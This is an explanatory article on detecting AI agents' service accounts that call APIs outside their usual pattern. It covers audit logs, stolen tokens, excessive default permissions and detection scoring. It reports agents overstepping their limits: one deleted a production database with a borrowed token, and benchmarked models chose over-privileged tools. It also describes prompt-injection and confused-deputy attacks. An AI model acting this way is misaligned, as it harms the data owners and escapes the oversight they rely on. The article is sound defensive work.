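# Detecting an AI agent's service account calling APIs outside its historical access pattern

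## Service accounts, agents and the log of API calls

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools or APIs to call to carry out a task. An API (application programming interface) is the set of operations that one program offers to others. Each operation, such as reading a file or deleting a database, is called a method. An agent needs an account to call methods that belong to a cloud provider or a company's internal systems. This is usually a service account, which is an account for software rather than a person. The nearest equivalent is a role in Amazon's cloud and a service principal in Microsoft's.

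Cloud providers log the calls each account makes, and a security team can compare each new call with that log. A type of call the account has never made before may mean that someone has stolen the account's credential, or that something the agent read has diverted it from its task. It may also mean that a colleague recently gave the agent a new job.

Permissions attach to the service account, not to the program using it. In Google Cloud's design, an owner gives the account a grant (permission to call a method on a resource), and the program uses the account as its identity. Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview* states that anything authenticating as the account can reach everything the account is permitted to reach. An agent that needs only a few of its account's permissions therefore has all of them.

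### One call, from request to log entry

In an invented example, a company's billing agent has a service account called "agent-billing". A clerk asks the agent whether a customer's March invoice went out. The host, the ordinary software around the model, has already given the model a list of tools with descriptions. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. The host turns that text into an API request, sends it, and adds the result to the model's input, where it may affect the next choice. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) traces this path and treats the tool call as the point where a security decision has to happen.

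The host sends the request with a credential, which is a key, token or certificate that lets its holder act as the account. Short-lived access tokens are among the most common kinds on Google Cloud. An owner can also create a service account key, the private half of a cryptographic key pair, which software outside the provider's network can use. In a step called authentication, the provider checks the credential to establish which account is calling. A thief with a copy of the key can pass this check as easily as the host can.

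The provider then checks authorization by looking for a grant that covers this method on this resource. Surapani and colleagues separate the two steps because either can fail without the other. A caller may hold a valid token, for example, and still lack authority for the specific request. They also point out that the user who asked for the task, the model that chose the action and the software that holds the credential may all be different parties. With an ordinary service account, the provider checks the credential but not the clerk's question or the model's choice.

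If the provider finds a grant, the service runs the method. The provider then writes an entry in the audit log, its record of which account called which method, on which resource, when and from where.

### What the entry holds and what it omits

Log formats differ between providers. The fields below come from *AuditLog*, the reference page for Google Cloud's format, except for the timestamp, which is part of the wrapper around the audit data.

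| Field | What it holds |
| --- | --- |
| `timestamp` | The time of the event |
| `serviceName`, `methodName` | The product and the operation |
| `resourceName` | The target, such as a dataset |
| `principalEmail` | The calling account, which Google Cloud sometimes redacts for privacy |
| `serviceAccountKeyName` | The service account key behind the credential, if there was one |
| `serviceAccountDelegationInfo` | The identities that acted through the account, in order |
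| `authorizationInfo` | Each permission the call needed, the resource, and whether the provider found a grant |
| `callerIp` | The caller's network address, or just "private" for some calls inside Google's own network |
| `callerSuppliedUserAgent` | The caller's description of its own software, which nobody authenticates |
| `request`, `response` | Some of the parameters and results |
| `status` | The outcome, with an error code if the call failed |

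No field in the log records the prompt, the task or why the model chose the call. The two closest are `reason` and `callerAgent`. The `reason` field, nested deep in the request metadata, can hold a reason for the request, but only if software supplies one. The `callerAgent` field is described as "Information set when the caller is an agent", but its type has no fields. Google Cloud also omits user-generated data, such as file contents, from the logged request and response. If the March invoice contained a hidden instruction addressed to the agent, the log could show that the agent opened the invoice, but not the instruction.

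A legitimate API call and a hijacked one can look the same in the audit log. To see what led to a call, an operator has to keep the agent's own trace of prompts and tool requests and match it to the log.

Gaps and duplicates in the log can also distort call counts. Google Cloud's *Understanding audit logs* describes four logs (Admin Activity, Data Access, System Event and Policy Denied). Data Access entries appear only if an administrator has enabled the relevant permission type in the policy. Otherwise, an agent could read customer records for months without appearing in the Data Access log. Long-running operations and streaming calls each produce two entries, one at the start and one at completion. The two entries share an operation ID, and a count that ignores it counts each of these calls twice.

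### Whose name the log shows

Logs are easiest to interpret when each agent has its own account. Google Cloud's Agent Identity gives each agent a separate identity and a certificate that lasts 24 hours. Developers cannot create long-lived keys for such an identity, and its access tokens for Google Cloud work only with the agent's certificate, so a stolen token alone is of little use. When the agent acts on its own authority, the log shows only the agent's identity, according to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*. A reader can tell that the billing agent made the call, but not which clerk's question led to it. The identity may also cover many running programs. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) notes that a single agent configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous instances.

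When several agents share an account, a log reader can tell only that one of them made the call. If the owner issued each agent its own key, the key name helps identify which one. Otherwise the reader has only the network address and the unauthenticated software description, which are weak evidence. Sharing also makes the account's history an unreliable baseline for any one agent. If the billing agent shared its account with a payroll agent that reads salary records every night, the billing agent's first read of a salary record would look like a routine call. The account would also need the grants of both agents, so each could do the other's work.

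This arrangement seems to be common. Otsuka and colleagues report, from another publication, that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities and 45.6% run them on shared API keys. A shared API key differs slightly from a shared service account, but it creates much the same problem for someone reading the logs. The figures are second-hand and best treated as rough.

With delegated authority, the user signs in and consents, and the agent receives a token that covers what the user allowed. The agent then acts on the user's behalf, for example on their Jira tasks or GitHub repositories. When the agent accesses Google Cloud resources this way, Google Cloud logs both the agent and the user, which is more than the log shows in either of the other setups. The user's name shows whose authority the agent used, but the user may not have asked for anything like the call. Chains of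 agents make it even harder to trace a call to a user's request. Otsuka and colleagues hold that each hand-over from one agent to the next must narrow the set of permitted actions, and they find no deployed standard for verifying a chain of several hand-overs.

### How common agent credentials are

The most direct recent figure comes from a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training and research organisation. Its *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event* (2026) reports that 73% of organisations are deploying agentic AI or automations that require credentials. "Automations" would seem to include a nightly backup script with an API key, so within this sample 73% is closer to an upper limit on the use of agents than an estimate of it.

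*Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs* (Infosecurity Magazine) gives the figure as 74%, from a sample of more than 500 security professionals. Another 5% did not know whether their organisation ran agentic AI. About 85% of respondents were in the United States, and the largest group of organisations had between 100 and 1,000 employees. A random sample of 500 would have a margin of error of about four points either way, so the one-point discrepancy is unimportant. But people who answer a security institute's questionnaire about identity are unlikely to come from a random sample of firms. *SANS 2026 ITDR Report* (Greene, 2026) states that the sponsors who supported the research had no role in the survey's design, data collection or analysis.

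Two of the survey's other figures are easy to misread. The survey found that 76% of organisations reported growth in non-human identities (the "NHIs" in the magazine's headline), which include service accounts and API keys. That is the share of organisations reporting growth, not the rate of growth. SANS Institute also reports that 92% of organisations fail to replace "the majority" of these credentials every 90 days, but this appears to count everyone except the 8% who replace more than three quarters of them. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 59% replace fewer than half and 15% do not know their rate, which would leave about 18% who replace between half and three quarters, and so do replace a majority. Either way, many credentials stay valid for months, and a copy works for as long as the original does.

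No single control over agents, including audit trails, was in use at more than 40% of organisations. A provider may well be writing an audit log for the rest, but most of them do not count it as a control over their agents.

### Why an agent's calls vary more than a script's

A script makes the calls its author wrote, so after a few runs the log contains nearly all the methods it will call until someone releases a new version. An agent chooses its calls at run time, based on the wording of the user's request and the tool descriptions, and on what earlier calls returned. Otsuka and colleagues explain that it may behave differently even with the same input, because the model samples its output partly at random and its context drifts. Google Cloud likewise contrasts the "deterministic backend workloads" that service accounts traditionally serve with agents that reason dynamically.

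Other things equal, a first-ever call is weaker evidence of trouble when it comes from an agent than from a script. This is an inference from how agents work, and the size of the difference will depend on the agent. A billing agent with four narrow tools may be nearly as regular as a script. An agent with a general-purpose API client can attempt any API call, and will succeed wherever the account has permission.

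### The granted, used and approved sets

Three sets of API methods help define "outside its historical access pattern" precisely. The granted set, G, contains the methods an account may call, and the provider's permission policy lists them. The used set, U, contains the methods the account called during the period being examined, as recorded in the audit log. The approved set, A, contains the methods the account's owner has agreed it needs, and is available only if somebody has written it down. Least privilege, the principle that an account holds only the permissions its work requires, means making G equal to A, provided the owner has judged the need correctly.

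Every successful call of a new kind uses a method in G but outside U. The method is outside U because the call is new, and in G because the provider must have found a grant for it. A call to a method outside G fails and leaves at most a record of the refusal.

G is the granted set at the moment of the call, so it includes a grant that an administrator added an hour earlier. The argument so far covers only methods, but a grant covers a method on a resource. If an agent has read invoices thousands of times and now uses the same method to read payroll files, the call is new only when the resource is considered along with the method. The same reasoning applies to pairs of methods and resources, though the sets are much larger.

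Suppose a service account named "agent-billing" is allowed to call 120 API methods, each of which requires exactly one permission of its own. Over 90 days, it made 9,000 calls, or 100 a day, to 20 distinct methods.

| Number of methods | Calls to each in 90 days | Total calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4,999 | 4,999 |
| 10 | about 399 on average | 3,992 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

G has 120 methods and U has 20. Any new kind of call that succeeds must go to one of the 100 methods in the bottom row, whether the agent makes it for a legitimate task or a thief makes it with the agent's key. Which methods fall in that row depends partly on the length of the log. Nine of the 20 methods in U were called only once, so with a somewhat shorter log, some of those nine would have counted as methods the account never uses.

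## How an agent's account comes to be used in new ways

The "agent-billing" account had permission for 100 methods it had never called. Unused permissions on that scale seem to be common. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis of several clouds, in which identities used only 1% of their permissions.

A first call to one of those unused methods can have several causes. Someone may have stolen the credential, or a hidden instruction may have steered the agent. The agent may have picked a more powerful tool than it needed, another program may be using the account, or the owner may have given the agent new work. In all five cases the account has permission to make the call, so the provider runs it. The cases differ in who chose the call and in what else appears in the log.

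### A stolen credential

Someone who steals a copy of the account's credential can make calls without involving the agent, and those calls pass the provider's checks just as the host's would. The log shows the correct account name, so the theft has to be detected from other evidence, such as the network address, the user-agent string, and the volume and order of the calls.

In August 2025 an intruder used tokens stolen from Drift, a product of the sales-software company Salesloft that powers an AI chat agent on many corporate websites. Customers had connected Drift to their Salesforce databases with OAuth tokens, which let one application access another on a customer's behalf. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported for Google that the intruder exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems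 between 8 August and at least 18 August. Because the tokens were valid, the intruder did not need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce.

Many of the calls came from exit points of Tor, a network that hides a caller's address, and others from rented cloud servers. The intruder counted the records in four Salesforce tables, then fetched user details and support cases, and later searched the exported data for passwords and cloud keys. The intruder deleted the query jobs, but the logs survived, so Larsen and colleagues advised customers to look for unusual activity by the "Drift connection user", the identity Drift used to access Salesforce.

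A detector that checked only which API methods the account called might have missed this activity. A chat agent connected to a customer database presumably queries it every day, so queries may not have been new for that account. The addresses, client software and volume are more likely to have stood out. This is a guess, because Larsen and colleagues give no record of Drift's normal calls.

Salesloft confirmed that intruders had access to its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens, according to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. Cyber Jill's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* quotes Larsen's figure of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, so the number of actual victims is less certain. Google assesses that the motive was to harvest more credentials.

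Salesloft's first notices understated the problem. On 20 August it asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not tell them that anyone had stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all active Drift tokens the same day. Salesloft also indicated at first that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. But on 28 August Google's investigators confirmed that the intruder had also taken tokens for Drift's email integration and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

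None of these reports suggests that the chat agent's model chose any of the calls. The agent is relevant because it had standing access to many companies' data.

### How much a default account can open

The damage a thief can do depends on the account's permissions, which the owner may never have chosen. *Double Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' security research team, Unit 42, describes a case in Vertex AI Agent Engine, the Google Cloud service that runs customers' agents. The researchers deployed their own malicious agent in a controlled environment and obtained the credential of the account that Google had attached to it by default. Google creates and manages these accounts, which it calls service agents.

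With that credential, the researchers could read every Cloud Storage bucket (a container for files) in the customer's project. They could also download restricted software packages from Google's repositories and read deployment files in a separate project that Google manages. A billing agent that needed one bucket of invoices would have had access to all the others too.

The deployment files named a restricted Google bucket, but the credential did not grant access to it. The token's scopes, which limit the Google APIs a token can reach, were broad enough to cover Gmail, Calendar and Drive. The account lacked the permissions those services also require, so Unit 42 describes the broad scopes as a latent risk. Google told the researchers that its controls prevent the service agent from altering production software.

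Google responded by revising its documentation to explain how Vertex AI uses accounts and resources. It recommended that customers replace the default account with one of their own and give it only the permissions the agent needs. It also changed the deployment process, so Unit 42's original code may no longer work. Unit 42 does not mention Google reducing the default permissions.

The finding is a demonstration, and Unit 42 reports no victims. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (31 March 2026) is easy to misread as describing a real breach, because it mentions unauthorised access to sensitive customer data. Another security company, XM Cyber, separately found that users with minimal permissions could take over Vertex AI service agents. Google responded that the services were "working as intended".

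If a real attacker used such an account to read files, only the choice of bucket might look new in any log of those reads, because the service agent may read storage every day.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an agent reads, so that the agent follows them. The model still picks the tool, and the host still sends the request with the agent's own credential from its usual address. But whoever wrote the hidden text determines the purpose of the call, and that person may have no account with the company.

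This is an example of what security researchers call the confused deputy problem, in which someone who lacks a permission gets a program that has it to use it for them. Suppose a company's backup program can read every file, and any employee can ask it to restore a file and email them a copy. A trainee asks for the payroll file. The file system checks that the backup program may read the file, but nothing checks whether the trainee may. The trainee receives the file even though the program's credential is safe and the permission check worked as designed.

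The backup program's developer can fix this fairly easily. The program can identify the trainee as the requester, so it can check the trainee's own permissions before it reads the file. This fix is harder for an agent, because the user's question and the contents of an invoice both reach the model as text, and the model may treat a sentence in the invoice as an instruction. The host then receives an ordinary tool call, with no reliable sign of which text led to it.

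Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a reported case on GitHub in which a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. They illustrate the excess authority with a user who asks a coding assistant to summarise the open issues in one repository, a task that needs two read-only tools. If the user has connected the assistant with an older type of GitHub token that carries full repository access, the assistant has about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and they work in every repository the user can reach. A token limited to reading that one repository would have prevented the attack.

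The agent in that example acts with the user's own authority, so delegation does not solve the problem. A log that recorded both the agent and the user would still leave out the person who wrote the instruction.

The individual calls may also look harmless, since a user might at another time want the agent to read a private repository or publish text. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa attribute the danger to the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. The most useful evidence in a log is therefore likely to be a sequence in which the agent opens material from outside, reads something it has never read before, and then sends something out. The instruction itself would be in the agent's own trace, if there is one.

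If the user had to approve each unusual call, a person could stop the agent before it used its credential to follow the hidden text. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa doubt that people review such requests well, citing a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the requests were reasonable, because if nearly all of them were, users may have approved too few.

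### An agent that picks more power than it needs

An agent can exceed its task even when no attacker is involved. If several tools could complete the task, the model may pick one with more authority than necessary. The authorisation check passes because the owner has already authorised every tool available to the agent.

In an experiment cited by Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 6 of 11 agents used a higher-privilege tool in more than 30% of cases, even though a lower-privilege one could have done the task. The experiment, reported in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), used 544 simulated scenarios in eight fields, including databases, healthcare and government. Each scenario gives the agent a task and six tools, three with lower privilege and three with higher, and any of them can finish the task. In one scenario, the task is to change an employee's manager. A lower-privilege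 tool does this through the normal HR system, while a higher-privilege tool writes directly to the employee database and skips the validation.

The design depends on the weaker tools being good enough, because otherwise choosing a stronger one would be sensible. Yang and colleagues kept a tool only if two AI models both judged it sufficient for the task. Two people with experience in AI safety then reviewed every scenario, and a third helped settle disagreements.

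Each agent had up to five turns. The lower-privilege tools returned temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a failed connection. The agent could retry the same tool, try another, move to a higher-privilege tool or stop. Yang and colleagues counted a scenario as over-privileged if the agent used a higher-privilege tool before trying every lower-privilege one.

The errors had a large effect. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool first in only 5 scenarios. It chose one after trying one lower-privilege tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35, so about nine in ten of its over-privileged choices followed a failure. Most models were especially likely to choose tools that gave administrator authority or bypassed a safety check, and least likely to choose tools that affected more users or systems than the task required.

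Ordinary safety training did not reliably reduce the use of tools with more privilege than the task needed. Yang and colleagues tested two small models with and without training to refuse harmful requests. The training made both far less likely to do harm, but the rate of over-privileged tool use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. Refusing a harmful request and choosing a low-privilege tool for a good request appear to be separate skills. Training aimed directly at tool privilege worked better, lowering the rate to about 19% in one small model.

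*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) reran the 544 scenarios on eight models in October 2026. It used the same measure and added a broader one, the share of scenarios in which the agent used a higher-privilege tool at any point. Every lower-privilege tool in the set-up works on the second call, so an agent doesn't need a stronger one even after trying all three once. The table covers the seven models with figures from both experiments.

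| Model | Over-privileged, Yang and colleagues | Over-privileged, Parkinson and colleagues | Any higher-privilege call, Parkinson and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
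| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% |

The last column matters most to someone reading a log, because an unnecessary call to a powerful method looks the same there however many weaker tools the agent tried first. Kimi K2.5 used a higher-privilege tool in 87.3% of scenarios, though its result on the original measure was moderate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used one, partly because it usually stopped and reported the errors, and it completed only 19.9% of the tasks.

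The exact rates are unreliable outside these set-ups. Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.9% in one experiment and 12.9% in the other, and Parkinson and colleagues note that model settings, tool order and hosting all differed. In their runs, Llama often responded to an error by calling a tool that did not exist. Both experiments used simulated tools that were designed to fail. When Parkinson and colleagues switched the failures off, Qwen3-8B used a higher-privilege tool in 8.1% of scenarios instead of 70.4%. An agent whose tools seldom fail should therefore overreach much less often than the rates in the table.

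An agent may still sometimes choose a tool with more privileges than the task needs. *FORTIS* (2026), another benchmark of such choices, covers ordinary conditions with no attacker. It identifies some everyday reasons for these choices: the stronger tool has fewer arguments to fill in, a request names several targets and the model picks a tool that handles them all at once, or the weaker tool lacks an optional feature.

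In an audit log, the typical trace would be one or more errors on routine methods, followed shortly by a first call to a more powerful method from the agent's usual address. The provider can't log a request that fails before reaching it, so the errors may be missing.

### The PocketOS deletion

An agent that can read files may also find a credential with more access than its own. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, says this happened to his company, which makes software for car rental firms. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the event to 24 April 2026.

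Crane gives this account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It looked for a token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete volumes. With one API call, the agent deleted the production database and the backups stored alongside it.

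Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the deleted database belonged to a Railway customer and reproduces the deletion request. Tom's Hardware quotes Railway admitting that deletions through its API were immediate and irreversible, although its dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo them. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to the API as well. Crane first wrote that the newest recoverable backup was three months old but later confirmed that the data had been recovered, according to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*.

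Crane is the only source for much of the rest, including the agent's task, its search for a token and the safety rules in its instructions. He also writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited and that each was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything, but this is disputable. Plushcap's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a third-party summary of Railway's post, describes the token as "account-scoped" and reports that Railway wanted to make it easier for users to select the right scope. That would mean narrower tokens existed and Crane had a broad one without realising it, though a second-hand summary is not enough to confirm this.

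The "confession" in Crane's title is also weak evidence. When he asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation may be accurate, but the model wrote it after the deletion, so it is not a record of what led to the call.

The provider logs each call under the credential's owner, so a deletion like this one, made with a borrowed token, would probably appear under the token's owner. A detector monitoring the agent's own account would then find nothing unusual. Keeping a separate history for each token would have given a clear signal, since a token used for web domains had deleted a volume. But according to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds, and an alert raised afterwards would not have stopped it.

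### A second program on the same account

Suppose a colleague needs a nightly export of invoices and notices that the agent's service account, "agent-billing", can already read them. The colleague runs the export script under that account to avoid requesting a new one. From then on, some of the account's calls come from the colleague's script instead of the agent, and they pass the access check because the script authenticates as the account.

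A nightly script that uses the agent's account is likely to leave more regular traces than a thief or a diverted agent. Several new kinds of call appear together on the first night, and the same kinds return at the same hour the next night. If the script uses the agent's key on the same server, timing may be the only way to tell its calls from the agent's.

Agents can also end up sharing an account without anyone deciding that they should. The default account in Unit 42's study was a "Per-Project, Per-Product Service Agent", meaning one account for each combination of customer project and Google product. Two agents deployed in the same project with default settings would presumably share that account. When the second agent started work, its activity would then look like a change in the first agent's behaviour.

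### A change of task, model or tools

The remaining cause is legitimate work. In the GitHub example, the user who wanted a summary of open issues may next ask the agent to fix a failing build, which requires it to write code for the first time. The model chooses which calls to make for the task the user sets. Either the account already had the permission but had never used it, or an administrator added it for the new task. If it was added, the policy change should appear in the Admin Activity log shortly before the first new call.

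Changing the model can have the same effect even when the task stays the same. In the rerun by Parkinson and colleagues, every model got the same scenarios, with the same tools in the same order. GPT-5.2 used a higher-privilege tool in 16.0% of the scenarios, and Kimi K2.5 did so in 87.3%. If an owner swaps one model for another to save money, the agent's account could start calling powerful methods within a day, even if its permissions and instructions stay the same.

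The wording of a tool description can affect which tools an agent uses, even when the wording has nothing to do with privilege. As a control, Parkinson and colleagues added a note about typical response time to each description. DeepSeek-v3.2's use of higher-privilege tools rose from 62.9% to 84.0% of scenarios, partly because the model became less likely to end a scenario without calling any tool.

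Security improvements also change an account's access pattern. When Parkinson and colleagues labelled each tool with its privilege and told the model to prefer the least powerful one, Qwen3.5-397B's use of higher-privilege tools fell from 77.2% to 39.3%. The share of tasks it completed without any higher-privilege tool rose from 18.8% to more than half. In a real deployment, some of the replacement calls could be new to the account and set off alerts, even though the change made the agent safer.

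These experiments show that an agent's calls can change sharply with no attacker and no new permissions. They measured choices among simulated tools, so their results cannot be used to predict how many alerts a new model or a reworded description would cause. The audit log has no field for the model or the tool descriptions, so the owner's dated record of changes may be the only way to connect the new calls to their cause.

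## Building a record of normal calls and scoring a new one

A detector can measure how unusual a new kind of call is by comparing it with a baseline, which is a summary of the account's past calls from the audit log. A person then has to work out why the account made the call, because the log seldom records the reason.

Dorothy Denning's 1987 intrusion-detection model keeps a historical profile of each user, matches every new audit record to the right profile, updates the profile when necessary and reports anomalies. A detector for service accounts can follow the same steps, with a profile for each account instead of each user.

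### From log entries to a baseline

The procedure has five steps:

1. Work out which account made each call.
2. Choose the fields to profile, such as the method and the source network.
3. Set a history window, such as the last 90 days.
4. For each account, count how often each value occurs in the window.
5. Compare each new call with those counts.

A log entry does not always make clear which account made the call. In Amazon's cloud, a program often works through a temporary session with its own short-lived key. *Towards Improved Anomaly Detection for Cloud Cybersecurity via Graph Neural Networks* (2026), a study of Amazon's audit log, CloudTrail, uses access keys and session names to trace these events to the original account. If a detector treated every session as a separate account, everything a session did would look new because it would have no history. The baseline should also use the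 account's unique identifier, because a later account can have the same name.

Each field needs a suitable level of detail. For the billing agent, these would be reasonable choices:

| Field | What to store | A change it could reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Method | The exact operation | The agent deletes a file for the first time |
| Resource | The bucket or dataset | The agent opens the payroll bucket |
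| Source network | The country or network provider | Calls arrive from Tor |
| Client software | The program's name, without its version | A command-line tool replaces the usual library |
| Time | The hour and day of the week | A second program starts making calls at 2 a.m. |

If the baseline stored the name of every invoice file, each new invoice would count as a departure. If it stored only the name of the storage service, the first read from the payroll bucket would look routine.

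Failed calls need separate counts from successful ones. Otherwise, an attacker's failed call to a method would make a later successful call to it look familiar. The CloudTrail study distinguishes 403 errors, where the provider denied access, from 400 errors, where the request was faulty. An agent may produce faulty requests every day, but a run of 403 errors on unfamiliar methods is more worrying because someone may be testing what a stolen key can do.

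### The first-seen rule

The simplest detector raises an alert when an account does something absent from its baseline. In pseudocode, a rule for new methods looks like this:

```
WINDOW = 90 days

every 5 minutes:
    recent = successful calls since the last run
    known  = every (account, method) pair among successful
             calls in the WINDOW before the last run

    for each distinct (account, method) pair in recent:
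        if the pair is not in known:
            raise an alert
```

Elastic, which makes software for searching and monitoring logs, offers this as a "new terms" rule. According to Elastic's *New terms rules*, the person writing the rule chooses a filter, a history window and one to three fields. The rule looks for a new value if there is one field, or a new combination of values if there are more.

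The choice of fields and time window can matter more than the rule's logic. *First Time Seen AWS Secret Value Accessed in Secrets Manager* (Jones, 2020) is a rule for Amazon's store of passwords and keys. Its April 2026 version raises an alert when a user successfully reads a secret for the first time in five days. The rule checks only the cloud account and user name, and ignores the name of the secret.

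If the billing agent reads its own database password every morning, its user name is always in the five-day history, so the rule raises no alert when the agent also reads the payroll system's password. If the agent reads its own password only once a week, the rule raises an alert every week, although the agent's behavior hasn't changed.

The description of an earlier version refers to the first read of a "specific secret value" within 15 days. A rule that worked that way would flag the agent's first read of the payroll password and ignore the weekly routine. It would also raise a false alert whenever the owner gave the agent a new secret to use.

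### Scoring how rare a call is

The first-seen rule treats a method the account has called once exactly like one it has called 5,000 times. A rarity score can tell them apart. It starts by estimating the probability that the account's next call will use a given method:

p = (n + a) / (N + aM)

Here n is the number of times the account called this method in the window, N is the total number of calls it made, and M is the number of methods that exist. The smoothing constant, a, adds a small imaginary count to every method. Without it, a method the account had never called would have a probability of zero.

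The score is −log₂ p, measured in bits. Each extra bit means the estimated probability is half as large. The table applies the formula to "agent-billing", the invented account with 9,000 calls in 90 days, using a = 1 and M = 1,000.

| Method | n | p | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The most common one | 4,999 | 5,000 / 10,000 | 1.0 bit |
| A moderately common one | 399 | 400 / 10,000 | 4.6 bits |
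| One called once | 1 | 2 / 10,000 | 12.3 bits |
| One never called | 0 | 1 / 10,000 | 13.3 bits |
| Any method, on a brand-new account | 0 | 1 / 1,000 | 10.0 bits |

With an alert threshold of 13 bits, the score gives the same alerts as the first-seen rule for this account. Lowering the threshold to 12 bits adds an alert the next time the agent calls any of the nine methods it has used once. With a = 1, a never-used method scores exactly one bit more than a once-used one, regardless of the history's length. A smaller constant widens this gap. With a = 0.01, the never-used method scores 19.8 bits and the once-used one 13.1, so a small value suits a defender who cares mainly about methods the account has never used.

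p is unreliable as a probability. The formula assigns a combined 9.8% to the 980 of 1,000 methods that the account has never called, which at 100 calls a day would mean about ten calls to new methods every day. A standard estimate called Good–Turing uses the proportion of past calls that went to methods seen only once. That is 9 in 9,000, or about one call to a new method every ten days, and even this assumes that the agent's work stays the same. The score is useful for ranking calls, but a team would have to set the threshold by testing it on real logs.

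A call's rarity also doesn't show how dangerous it is. The agent's first request for a list of data centres and its first deletion of a database would both score 13.3 bits. To account for this, the CloudTrail study labels each API action according to whether it carries any of four kinds of security risk. A simpler approach is to list destructive or sensitive methods and give them a lower alert threshold.

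The formula also works for fields other than the method, and a detector can add the scores together. Suppose that all 9,000 calls came from one network, and that there are 1,000 possible networks. A call from the usual network scores about 0.2 bits, and a call from a new one scores 13.3. A thief who makes the account's most common call from a new network scores 14.3 bits in total, compared with about 12.4 for the agent when it uses its usual network to call a method it has used only once before. A detector could have picked out the Drift intruder's calls through Tor this way.

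### Familiar values in a new combination

Adding separate scores for each field works only if the fields are roughly independent. Suppose the billing agent reads thousands of files from the invoice bucket, and every day it writes a total to the payroll bucket. If it then reads a file from the payroll bucket for the first time, the combined score is low because the read method and the bucket are both familiar.

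To catch a new combination of familiar items, the detector has to count pairs. Elastic's documentation gives the example of a user and a computer that have both appeared before, but never together. Another Elastic rule flags an account that attaches a permission policy to a role it has not changed in the last 14 days, even if the account and the role are both well known.

Pairs give a detector much more to learn. With 20 methods, 50 buckets and three networks, there are 3,000 possible combinations. The billing agent made only three times that many calls in 90 days, and more than half of them used a single method. Many legitimate combinations would therefore go unused in that period and set off an alert the first time they occurred.

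It seems better to choose a few combinations that each correspond to a particular kind of misuse. Combining method and resource would catch the payroll read. Combining credential and source network would help detect a stolen key, and Elastic's rule *AWS IAM Long-Term Access Key First Seen from Source IP* uses that pair. Its documentation lists innocent causes of alerts, including travel, changing VPN addresses and automation that runs on a new server.

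### The order of calls

Sometimes even the pairs are familiar and only the order is new. Suppose the billing agent has two regular tasks. In one, it opens an incoming email, reads an invoice and updates a record. In the other, it reads the customer list and emails a summary to the accountant. If it opens an incoming email, reads the customer list and then sends an email, each call looks normal by itself, but the agent may be following an instruction hidden in the incoming email.

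Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, developed a simple way to detect changes in a program's behavior. They studied system calls, the requests a program makes to its operating system, such as to open a file. For each program, they built a database of which calls came one place after each call, two places after, and so on. They then counted the pairs of calls in a new run that were missing from the database.

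With a limit of two places, the method compares three pairs of the billing agent's calls. The agent has never read the customer list directly after opening an incoming email, and has never sent an email two places after opening an incoming email, so those two pairs are mismatches. It has often sent an email directly after reading the customer list, so the third pair matches.

Forrest and colleagues tested the method mainly on sendmail, a program that delivers email. They sent 112 test messages designed to cover its normal behaviour. These produced more than 1.5 million system calls, but only about 1,500 database entries for sequences of six calls. After about 3,000 calls, almost no new patterns appeared.

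With sequences of six calls, successful attacks on sendmail produced mismatch rates between 0.3% and 4.2%. Normal runs produced no mismatches because the database already included them. A harmless fault, in which two accounts kept forwarding mail to each other, produced a rate of 1.8%, so a threshold low enough to catch every attack would also have flagged the fault. The results come from one typical trace of each event, and Forrest and colleagues call them preliminary. In a 1998 follow-up, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji also concluded that short sequences separate normal from abnormal behaviour well in several common Unix programs.

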